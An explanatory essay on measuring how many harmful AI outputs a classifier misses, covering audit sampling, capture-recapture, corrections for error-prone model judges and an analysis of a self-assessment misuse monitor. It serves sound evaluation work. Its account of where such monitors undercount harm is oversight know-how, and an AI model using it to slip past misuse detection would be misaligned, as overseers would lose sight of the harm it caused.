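Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But the doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. That gives 67 detected cases and 50 missed ones, so recall falls to 57%. The share of healthy patients who had a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%.

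According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who got a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with worrying symptoms, the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans were sicker than the other 360, and the corrected recall is too low. User reports can cause the same error. Say reviewers read 1,000 unflagged outputs that users had reported and find 20 of A's 100 misses. Applying that 2% rate to all the unflagged outputs gives an estimated 19,782 misses and a recall of 4%. The operator could correct reported and unreported outputs separately, much as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for patients who take several screening tests. Reviewers would still have to read some outputs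 that were neither flagged nor reported.

Another shortcut is to use a weaker check for the unflagged items. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no sign of a clot. An operator who counts an unflagged output as harmless because nobody complained is taking a similar shortcut, but a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than medical follow-up.

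Researchers who study decision-making call this problem selective labels, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In their standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if the judge releases the defendant. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, which corrections based on recorded data can't account for. The paper's solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If the court assigns cases at random, the outcomes of the most lenient judge's cases can show how a stricter rule would have performed. A moderation team could do something similar if it assigned batches at random and some reviewers read far more of the unflagged items than others, but choosing the items at random is simpler.

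### What a random audit can find

An audit sample is a set of items drawn for review with known probabilities, including items that the classifier did not flag. If reviewers draw 10,000 of A's 989,110 unflagged outputs at random, they find one of the 100 misses on average, and about 36% of such audits find none.

An audit that finds nothing still limits how many misses there can be. If a share q of the unflagged outputs are misses, the chance that n random draws all come up harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

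(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 10,000, the upper limit is 0.03% of the unflagged outputs, or about 297 misses. Since A has 900 correct flags, its recall is at least 900/1,197, or 75%, with 95% confidence.

The next table shows the likely results if A really has 100 misses. The last column uses the same reasoning as the rule of three.

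| Misses found in 10,000 reviews | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Lower 95% limit for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 19% | 198 | 82% | 59% |
| 3 | 6% | 297 | 75% | 54% |

A single output can change estimated recall by 10 percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100% after 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study found no missed cases, but finding just one would have lowered the corrected recall to 70%.

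They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had their true state checked. The test's true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A fully checked study of 100 people would have been about as precise. The reliability of the corrected estimates depended on how many missed cases the checks found, so checking more people didn't necessarily help. When 60% of the participants were checked but hardly any of them were missed cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

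To estimate the number of classifier A's misses to within 20%, with 95% confidence, the operator would have to find about half of them in a random audit, which means reading about 485,000 outputs. That is barely practical, but the operator may not need so much precision. Classifier A has so many correct flags that its recall would be 95% with 50 misses and 86% with 150, a range narrow enough for many decisions.

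### Reviewing high scores more often

Auditors can use the classifier's scores to focus on outputs that are more likely to be misses. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are among the 9,891 highest-scoring unflagged outputs, which are the top 1%, and the other 20 are among the remaining 979,219. A stratified audit divides the unflagged outputs into groups like these, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

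If reviewers read 5,000 outputs from each stratum, they will find about 40 misses in the top one. That stratum holds almost twice as many outputs as they read, so they will estimate about 80 misses there. They will probably find none in the rest, because 5,000 reviews have only a 10% chance of including any of the 20 misses there. By the rule of three, finding none is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3/5,000, or about 590 misses among the 979,219 outputs there.

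The typical error of the estimate (its standard error) falls from about 99 misses in the simple random audit to 63, but the guaranteed minimum recall can also fall. Even if we ignore the uncertainty in the top stratum, there could be 80 + 590 = 670 misses, so recall might be as low as 57%. A simple random audit that found no misses would have guaranteed recall of at least 75%.

Part of this uncertainty comes from splitting the reviews equally. The standard formula for the best allocation makes each stratum's sample proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the stratum's size and p is the share of misses in it. Here, that assigns about 1,670 reviews to the top stratum and 8,330 to the rest. The standard error falls to about 52, and if reviewers find no misses in the rest, there could still be up to about 350 there, instead of 590. An operator doesn't know p in advance and has to guess it or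 estimate it from a small pilot audit. If the operator is mainly worried about a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, it makes sense to assign even more reviews to low-scoring items.

### Weighting the reviewed items

Instead of forming strata, the operator can give every item its own probability of review and weight the results by 1 divided by that probability, as in the correction for recent posts. If πᵢ is the probability for item i, and yᵢ is 1 if reviewers find it harmful and 0 if not, the inverse-probability estimate is

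estimated misses = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the reviewed unflagged items

A miss that had a 1% chance of review counts as 100 misses. The estimate is correct on average as long as the probabilities are known and every miss has some chance of selection. If items are drawn independently, its variance is

variance = sum of (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ over all the misses, found or not

In the equal split, each output in the top stratum had a 50.6% chance of review, and each of the others had a 0.51% chance. The 20 misses outside the top stratum therefore account for almost all the variance, contributing about 3,900 compared with 78 from the 80 misses inside it.

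The operator can't calculate this variance directly, because it depends partly on misses that nobody has found. The usual substitute is the sum of (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ² over the misses that the audit found. In the 90% of audits that find nothing in the rest, this sum leaves out the main source of uncertainty. The operator would then typically report 79 misses with a standard error of 9, and the resulting interval of 62 to 96 doesn't contain the true number. When an audit finds no misses in a large stratum, the operator should therefore report that stratum's rule-of-three limit next to the estimate.

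Pinterest uses this kind of weighting every day to measure the prevalence of violating content. Dobi and colleagues make an image's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the platform's safety models. They add a small constant to the score so that no image has zero chance of selection, and they give unscored images a typical score. This raised the share of violating images in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. The operator can then calculate recall by dividing the harmful items that the classifier caught by the estimated total, provided both figures count items or both count views.

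Relying too heavily on the score to choose items for review can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 reviews, using the score made the interval 46% narrower, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged, because a few violations with low scores got very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

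*Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, simulates an online marketplace with a few counterfeit listings. A classifier marks suspicious listings, the platform samples these at a higher rate, and a moderator who sometimes makes mistakes checks the sample. The estimator weights each verdict by the inverse of the listing's probability of being sampled and adjusts for the moderator's known error rates. Its bias was close to zero in nearly all settings, and at a prevalence of 0.5%, practically all of the error came from chance variation. Improving the moderator's accuracy made more difference than improving the classifier.

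The thesis's results show little sign of the "non-negligible bias" that, according to its summary, targeted sampling may introduce. They also don't establish how many reviews targeting saves. In the design highlighted for its accuracy, reviewers check 95% of the suspicious listings and 20% of the others, which is at least a fifth of the marketplace. The random samples cover only 5% or 10%, so some of the improvement must come from the extra reviews. As Leipus points out, targeting only reallocates a fixed number of reviews, and when violations are extremely rare, even a well-targeted audit may find just a few.

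Strata and weights can also be combined. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the items into strata, allocates reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size, and favours suspicious items within each one. The fixed shares prevent a misleading score from concentrating all the reviews in one part of the data. On a set of breast cancer records, the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while weighting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. On images of handwritten digits that a classifier misread 1% of the time, the combination was about nine times as efficient, so it would need roughly a ninth of the labels for the same precision. On another set of digits, however, weighting alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling and the combination only 2.2 times.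 These experiments estimated the overall error rate, which for a harm classifier consists mostly of false alarms, so the gains may not carry over to recall.

### Adaptive audits and training data

In an adaptive audit, reviewers use early results to decide where to look next. They might read 1,000 outputs, find several misses in Turkish, and raise the review probability for Turkish outputs in the next round. The estimate stays valid if the operator records the probability used for each draw and keeps all probabilities above zero. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) develops a method of this kind for very rare classes. The practical drawback is that each round must wait for the previous round's labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prefer a fixed design because many teams send all their items for labelling in one batch.

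Active learning also uses a model to choose which items people label, but its purpose is to improve the model. It works well for collecting training examples. Markov and colleagues combined random samples of OpenAI's traffic with items that scored above a threshold and items whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the items selected this way were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For hateful content with threats, the share was 0.67%, compared with 0.03% of random items.

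Labels drawn mostly from flagged items can't serve as a test set without weights. Say a developer labels half of A's flagged outputs and 1% of the unflagged ones. The labelled set then contains 450 correct flags and one miss on average, so recall appears to be 99.8%. It also contains 4,995 false alarms and 9,890 harmless outputs that A didn't flag, so the false-positive rate appears to be 34% instead of 1%. If each correct flag is counted twice and the miss 100 times, to undo the uneven sampling, recall returns to 90%. Correcting for prevalence instead wouldn't help, because both rates are already wrong.

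Weighting can't make a test set representative if it consists only of the 2,000 items closest to a score of 0.5, because no other item had a chance of being selected. The developer can avoid this problem by setting aside a random part of the labelled data for testing, which the random stream in OpenAI's procedure could provide.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked. The items flagged by two detectors of harmful content can serve as the two catches.

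Suppose that a second classifier, D, runs on the same million outputs as A, and reviewers read all of its flags. They confirm that 500 of the outputs it flagged are harmful, and A had flagged 450 of those. If D's finds are typical of harmful outputs in general, A's recall is 450/500, or 90%. A's own 900 correct flags must then be 90% of the total, so

estimated harmful outputs = 900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000

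Together, the two classifiers found 950 different harmful outputs and missed an estimated 50. This estimate doesn't require reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs. As with an audit, the estimate is more precise when more harmful outputs are found. If D had found only 20 harmful outputs, 18 of them also flagged by A, A's estimated recall would still be 90%, but the 95% interval would run from 70% to 97%.

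The method assumes that D is as likely to find an output that A missed as one that A caught. Two classifiers with similar training data will probably violate this assumption, since the same content is easy or hard for both to detect. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 harmful outputs use coded language that neither classifier detects. A finds 900 of the other 920, and D finds 500 of them. Even if the two are independent on those 920, they will both find about 489 of them. The estimated total is then 900 × 500 / 489 = 920, which leaves out the 80 coded outputs. The operator would estimate 20 misses instead of 100, and a recall of 98% instead of 90%.

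The estimate can also be too high. If A blocks what it flags and the second detector is user reports, users can't report the outputs A caught because they never see them. The overlap is then close to zero, which makes the estimated total far too large. With a third detector, the operator can check whether some pairs overlap more than they should, but still can't detect harm that all three miss. It helps to choose detectors that work differently, such as a text classifier and an investigation of suspicious accounts. Two similar classifiers are very likely to miss some of the same cases, so I would treat an estimate of missed cases based on them as a minimum.

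### Learning from confirmed harm alone

Some operators have a list of confirmed harmful items and a mass of items that nobody has judged. Elkan and Noto showed in 2008 how to learn from such positive and unlabelled data. Their method starts with a model that predicts whether an item is on the confirmed list, which is a different question from whether it is harmful. If every harmful item has the same probability c of being on the list, whatever its content, then

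probability of being on the list = c × probability of being harmful

Dividing the model's predictions by c therefore gives the probability of harm. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the model's predictions over confirmed items held out of training. This works if the content of those items leaves no doubt that they are harmful, because their probability of harm is then 1. If the list has 300 outputs and c is 0.3, there are about 1,000 harmful outputs in all.

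The key assumption is that c is the same for all harmful items. The confirmed list would then be a random sample of the harmful outputs, and the operator could estimate A's recall as the share of listed outputs that A flags. Real lists rarely meet this condition. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are blatant and A flags 690 of them, while the other 300 are subtle and A flags 210. If users report 40% of the blatant outputs but only 5% of the subtle ones, A will have flagged about 97% of the reported outputs, although its recall on all 1,000 is 90%.

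If the list comes from reviews of A's own flags, c is zero for every miss. The method then has no examples of what A overlooks, and a more powerful model won't supply them. A small random audit can test the assumption. If the misses it finds look different from the items on the list, the assumption is wrong.

### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems (Article 15(1)(e)). They must report at least once a year, or every six months for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy, which items to test, or whose judgement counts as correct.

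Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" in the Act should mean precision and recall. They draw on the EU's AI Act, which also requires "accuracy" without defining it. The AI Act grew out of expert guidelines that state that accuracy may not be the most suitable measure for every application. They also connect each measure to a right in the EU Charter. Low precision means a platform takes down a lot of lawful speech, which interferes with freedom of expression. Low recall leaves discriminatory content online, which affects the right to non-discrimination. They advise against reporting F1 alone because it hides whether a platform removes too much or too little.

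This scholarly interpretation doesn't bind platforms. Under the draft reporting templates available when Wei and colleagues wrote, platforms would report only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". To show how little an accuracy rate can mean, Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of its removals were wrong, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%.

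The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the cost of measuring recall matters legally as well. Wei and colleagues propose a stratified audit of the content that remains visible:

1. A classifier scores the visible items, and the platform divides them into equally large groups by score.
2. People label a small pilot sample from each group.
3. The pilot results show in which groups the labels vary most, and those groups get most of the remaining reviews.
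4. The platform combines the groups' results in proportion to their size.

The classifier affects only which items people read, so a bad one makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it. On the news comments that the keyword filter had missed, of which 4.1% were toxic, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst versions saved no labels. At lower prevalences, adding more groups didn't help, because each group's pilot sample became too small to guide the allocation. That is a concern for classifier A, whose misses make up 0.01% of its unflagged outputs.

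Wei and colleagues also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022. In r/politics, they estimated that 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, while moderators had removed 0.77% of all comments. Even if every removed comment had been a personal attack, recall would have been about 10%. In r/legaladvice, the same calculation gave 84%, but moderators there also remove many off-topic comments, so the true figure may be much lower. The data didn't distinguish removals by people from removals by programs, although the legal duty covers only automated moderation.

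The confidence intervals in the Reddit study look far too narrow. Each community's estimate is based on 400 labelled comments, so the 1.5% for r/legaladvice represents six personal attacks. The paper gives a 95% interval of 81% to 86% for recall there, but treating the 400 comments as a simple random sample gives roughly 70% to 92%, and stratification would narrow that only a little. This is consistent with the paper's own calculation that estimating the 1.5% prevalence to within 20% would take about 5,000 labels. The difference between r/politics and r/legaladvice is large enough to remain clear even with the wider intervals. The claim that r/politics has the most personal attacks of the six communities is less secure, because it had 28 attacks in 400 comments and r/AskReddit had 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

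## What if the human or model that supplies the reference labels is wrong?

An audit counts a classifier's misses correctly only if the reviewers recognise them, and reviewers make mistakes. Many developers now use a language model as the judge because having people read a million outputs is expensive, so they are comparing one fallible classifier with another.

### Small error rates at low prevalence

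Suppose a model judge labels all 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its recall is 95%, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless, is 99%. It labels 950 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones as harmful, so the estimated share of harmful outputs is 1.09%, when the true share is 0.1%.

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them. Write t for the judge's recall, f for its false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) and π for the true prevalence. As Collot and colleagues set out, the judge reports a prevalence of

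y = t × π + f × (1 − π)

The right-hand side equals f + (t − f)π, and solving for π gives

π = (y − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here it gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true 0.1%.

But if the judge's specificity is really 98.9% instead of 99%, the same reported 1.09% gives (0.01094 − 0.011) / (0.95 − 0.011), which is slightly below zero. An error in the judge's recall matters far less. If recall were 85% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

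A typical validation set is too small to measure the judge's specificity precisely enough to estimate the prevalence of rare harmful content. If experts check the judge on 1,000 harmless outputs and find 10 errors, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.58%. To estimate the prevalence to within a fifth of its value, the experts would need to check the judge on about 1.1 million harmless outputs. They could get the same precision without the judge by reading about 96,000 random outputs and counting the harmful ones.

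The correction is therefore nearly useless when the judge's false-positive rate is ten times the prevalence. It works much better for common behaviour, such as a model giving wrong answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) applies it to such cases, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. At low prevalence, those intervals would at least show how uncertain the corrected estimate is.

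### Errors that the classifier and the judge share

A classifier's measured performance against the judge's labels also depends on whether the classifier and the judge make the same mistakes. Classifier A flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones. The judge has the error rates above, and the table shows A's measured performance under different assumptions about how much their mistakes overlap.

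| Judge's errors | A's measured precision | A's measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true values) | 8.3% | 90% |
| Unrelated to A's errors | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| It misses only what A misses, and half of its false alarms are also A's | 54% | 54% |
| It misses only what A misses, and all of its false alarms are also A's | 100% | 99.5% |

In the second row, the judge marks 10,940 outputs and A flags only 955 of them (855 harmful and 100 harmless), so A appears to catch 9% of the harm when it actually catches 90%. In the last row, the judge marks every output that A flags, so A's measured precision is 100%, although eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong. The judge's recall and specificity are the same in both rows, so an evaluator can't tell which row applies from a validation report that gives only these two figures.

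Two language models are quite likely to share errors. For example, both may label a news report that quotes a threat as a threat. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The classifier and the judge probably share even more errors if developers trained the classifier on labels from the judge or a closely related model.

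High agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a paper on the safety of models that interpret images, uses GPT-5 as the judge and measures its agreement with other judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5's kappa was 0.68 with human annotators, 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that GPT-5 is a "reliable and unbiased evaluation judge". But GPT-5 may agree more with the other models than with people because the models share mistakes, or because the human annotators were careless, in which case the models might be right. Experts could find out by re-examining the items on which all three models agree with each other but not with the humans.

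### Combining fallible raters without a gold standard

If no rater is reliable enough to serve as the standard, the pattern of agreement among raters can still show how reliable each one is. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for this in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of whether patients were fit for surgery. Applied to harmful outputs, their model jointly estimates the prevalence of harm, each rater's error rates, and the probability that each output is harmful.

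1. Give each output a starting probability of being harmful, such as the share of raters who marked it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were partial labels, and use them to calculate the prevalence and each rater's recall and false-positive rate.
3. Recalculate each output's probability with Bayes' theorem, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

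If three raters each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the prevalence is 0.1%, the third step gives these probabilities.

| Raters who mark the output | Probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| One of three | 0.3% |
| Two of three | 56% |
| Three of three | 99.8% |

A majority vote would treat the last two rows alike, but it is still much better than a single rater. It finds 896 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and marks only 298 harmless ones as harmful, compared with 9,990 for one rater.

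These figures hold only if the raters' verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an output is harmful, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. If 0.2% of the harmless outputs, perhaps fiction with realistic threats, misled all three raters, they would unanimously label about 2,000 harmless outputs as harmful, in addition to the 512 they correctly label as harmful. The Dawid-Skene model would then count nearly all of these outputs as harmful, estimate the prevalence at almost three times its true value, and overestimate the raters' reliability.

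With three raters, the data can't show whether the model is wrong to assume that raters err independently given the true label. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater). A fourth rater provides fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, so the evaluator can check whether the model fits. But if all four raters tend to miss the same harmful content, the model may fit well and still be wrong.

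Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters are enough to estimate error rates without true labels if both rate two groups with different prevalences. Their example was two skin tests for tuberculosis. Each group provides three independent numbers, which gives six in total to solve for six unknowns: each group's prevalence and each rater's recall and false-positive rate. A developer might run two judges on ordinary traffic and on traffic from accounts that users have reported.

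The method uses the fact that independent raters agree more often than chance only because some items really are harmful. If J₁ and J₂ are the two raters' recall minus their false-positive rate, then

share marked by both − (share marked by the first × share marked by the second) = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

For two judges with 95% recall and 99% specificity, this excess is about 880 outputs per million in ordinary traffic. If both judges also mark the same 2,000 harmless outputs as harmful, the excess more than triples, which raises the method's estimate of how common harm is or how accurate the judges are.

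Hui and Walter also assume that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. That is doubtful for reported and ordinary accounts, because reported accounts may post more borderline material, on which raters make more mistakes, and their violations may be easier to recognise. Dividing the traffic at random would keep the error rates equal, but it would also make the prevalences equal, and the method would fail. As with capture-recapture, both methods are safest with raters that make different kinds of mistakes, such as a language model and a trained reviewer, and with some expert labels to check the result.

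### Adding a few expert labels to many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses expert labels to correct the judge's average directly. The judge labels everything, experts label a random sample, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in that sample:

estimated prevalence = share that the judge marks overall − (share that the judge marks in the sample − share that the experts mark in the sample)

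In a typical sample of 10,000 outputs, the judge would mark 109 as harmful and the experts 10, so the judge's rate exceeds the experts' by 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 1.09% gives 0.10%. If the experts are right, this estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, and it doesn't require conditional independence.

The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. With the same judge at a prevalence of 10%, experts would need to label only about a sixth as many outputs. At 0.1%, using the judge makes the estimate less precise, because the number of false alarms varies more from sample to sample than the number of harmful outputs does. A later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic avoids this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. At 0.1%,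 the best weight is about 0.09, so the judge's verdicts have little effect on the estimate.

| Use of 10,000 expert labels | Typical error in the estimated number of harmful outputs (true number: 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | about 315 |
| Random sample, original prediction-powered estimate | about 1,000 |
| Random sample, with the best weight | about 300 |
| 2,000 labels on outputs the judge marked, 8,000 on the rest | about 100 |

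The last row is a stratified audit that uses the judge's verdict to form the two groups. The judge flags 1.1% of the traffic, which contains 950 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, so it is very useful for deciding what experts should read, even though its verdicts add little to a random sample.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Developers testing their most capable model often have no better model to use as the judge.

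### Choosing a model judge

A developer who has several candidate judges can test them on a golden set, a collection of items with labels from experts. The main reason why Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this choice follows from the formula for measured prevalence. If one AI model produces more harmful outputs than another, the judge reports the difference as

measured difference = (t − f) × true difference

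The factor t − f is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the judge with 95% recall and 99% specificity, it is 0.94. If two models' true rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the rates measured with the judge are 1.09% and 1.19%. Both are far too high, but their difference is nearly right. A judge with a J of 0.2 would shrink the difference to a fifth of its true size.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which three judges with random error rates compared five AI models. In each simulation, the researchers used a golden set of 800 items to pick a judge. They picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of simulations when they used balanced accuracy, 70.7% with macro-F1, 67.5% with accuracy and 61.7% with F1.

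The harm rates in these simulations ranged from 1% to 50%, and the advice can be wrong at 0.1%. J determines how much of the true difference the judge preserves, but a judge with many false alarms also adds noise. The judge above has a balanced accuracy of 0.97, while a judge with classifier B's recall of 60% and false-positive rate of 0.1% has a balanced accuracy of 0.80. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two AI models at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluation would require about 200,000 outputs from each model with the first judge but about 83,000 with the second, even though the second misses eight times as much harm.

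The golden set may also be too small to tell such judges apart. A balanced set of 800 items contains 400 harmless ones. The first judge would raise about four false alarms on these, and the second would probably raise none. For rare harm, the set needs many more harmless items than harmful ones because the false-positive rate must be known very precisely, although Collot and colleagues consider a balanced set ideal. They also recommend including responses from several AI models, since a judge may treat some models' responses differently from others'.

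They advise against using kappa to choose a judge, partly because it measures consistency between raters rather than accuracy and falls sharply when one class is rare. The judge with 95% recall and 99% specificity would have a kappa of 0.94 against perfect labels on a balanced set, but 0.16 at a prevalence of 0.1%. A kappa of 0.68 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the positive class was.

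Anthropic also recommends validating AI graders against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The number of expert labels needed depends on the purpose. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses after checking it against human labels on 100 examples. The check rightly excluded the 25 examples in the judge's instructions and found moderate to high agreement. For features that are common among refusals, 100 examples give a fair idea of the judge's quality, but they would be far too few for rare harm. Even if a judge made no mistakes on 100 harmless outputs, its false-positive rate could still be 3%, which is thirty times the prevalence in the running example.

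### When careful reviewers disagree

All these methods assume that each item has a correct label that raters sometimes get wrong, but some disagreements don't fit that assumption. Two careful reviewers can understand a joke about a religious group equally well and still disagree about whether it demeans the group. More training may not make them agree, because the policy doesn't settle the question. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's mental-health responses for OpenAI may have disagreed partly for this reason.

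The Dawid-Skene model treats disagreement between reviewers as error. If only one of five reviewers recognises a coded insult, because she belongs to the group it targets, the model treats her as prone to false alarms and gives her labels less weight on other items, even though she may be the only one who is right.

When harm is rare, the way disputed items are treated can change the prevalence several-fold. Suppose that 1,000 of the million outputs are clearly harmful and every reviewer marks them. For each of another 3,000, 40% of reviewers would mark the output as harmful. No reviewer marks the rest.

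| Rule | Outputs counted as harmful |
|---|---|
| All five reviewers mark it | 1,031 |
| At least three of five mark it | 1,952 |
| Each output counts by the share of reviewers who mark it | 2,200 |
| At least one of five marks it | 3,767 |

Majority vote is simple and works well against careless mistakes, because different reviewers rarely make them on the same item. But it makes the labels on disputed items look more certain than they are. For each of the 3,000 disputed outputs, a panel of five has a 32% chance of reaching a majority for "harmful", so a second panel would reverse many of the first panel's labels. A classifier would seem to make errors on these outputs however it labeled them.

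Evaluators can keep the distribution of reviewers' labels instead of reducing it to a single label. If two of five reviewers mark an output as harmful, its label is 0.4, and flagging it counts as 0.4 of a correct flag and 0.6 of a false alarm. This preserves the difference between clear and borderline violations, and it lets the evaluator check whether a classifier's scores are near 0.4 for outputs with that split. But it requires several reviewers per item, and five people give only a rough estimate of the split. The distribution also doesn't determine what the operator should do with the output, since a platform must either take a post down or leave it up.

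In expert adjudication, a senior reviewer or a small group discusses and decides each disputed item under the written policy. This makes most sense when reviewers disagree because they lack knowledge, for example about whether a chemical procedure would work. It also suits policies that need consistent enforcement, because the reasons for each decision can be added to the guidelines. However, the evaluation then treats the adjudicators' view as correct by definition. If they all have the same background, their agreement may hide real disagreement among users.

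An evaluator can combine the three by sending disputes about facts or policy wording to experts and keeping the distribution of labels where the experts still disagree. Reporting recall separately for clear and disputed items shows whether a classifier misses flagrant violations or only those that reviewers disagree about.

### What Anthropic's 78% measures

In October 2026, Anthropic published figures for a classifier that it had scored against another classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. The system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how high a priority the conversation should have for human review, and whether Claude refused. Claude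 then adds a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the system keeps the intermediate results from when the model first processed the conversation.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (a language model instructed to look for misuse) had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Business Today reports that the system only flags conversations for further investigation, while separate real-time safeguards do the blocking.

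The 78% is agreement with the stronger classifier, so it is recall only if that classifier flags every harmful conversation and nothing else. Suppose that 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier also flags 1,000, of which 700 are harmful. If self-assessment flags 780 of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, its recall of harm could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. It is 48% if those 780 include all 300 harmless conversations and self-assessment finds none of the 300 harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed. It is 100% if the 780 include all 700 harmful conversations and self-assessment also finds the 300 that the stronger classifier missed.

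The "potentially harmful" label also depends on the request, and the assessment records separately whether Claude refused. A conversation in which Claude refused a request for malware can therefore count as a positive.

If the stronger classifier's flags were correct and 0.1% of conversations were harmful, the precision of self-assessment would be

(0.78 × 0.001) / (0.78 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 7.2%

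In a million conversations, the classifier would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so about one flag in fourteen would be correct. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 44%. Reviewers can start with the conversations that have the highest priority scores, where precision is probably higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from the published percentages. If the system doesn't block anything, a false alarm mainly wastes reviewers' time and reduces the user's privacy somewhat.

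The true precision may be somewhat higher than a comparison with the stronger classifier suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier would also have missed those conversations, the comparison would count them as false alarms.

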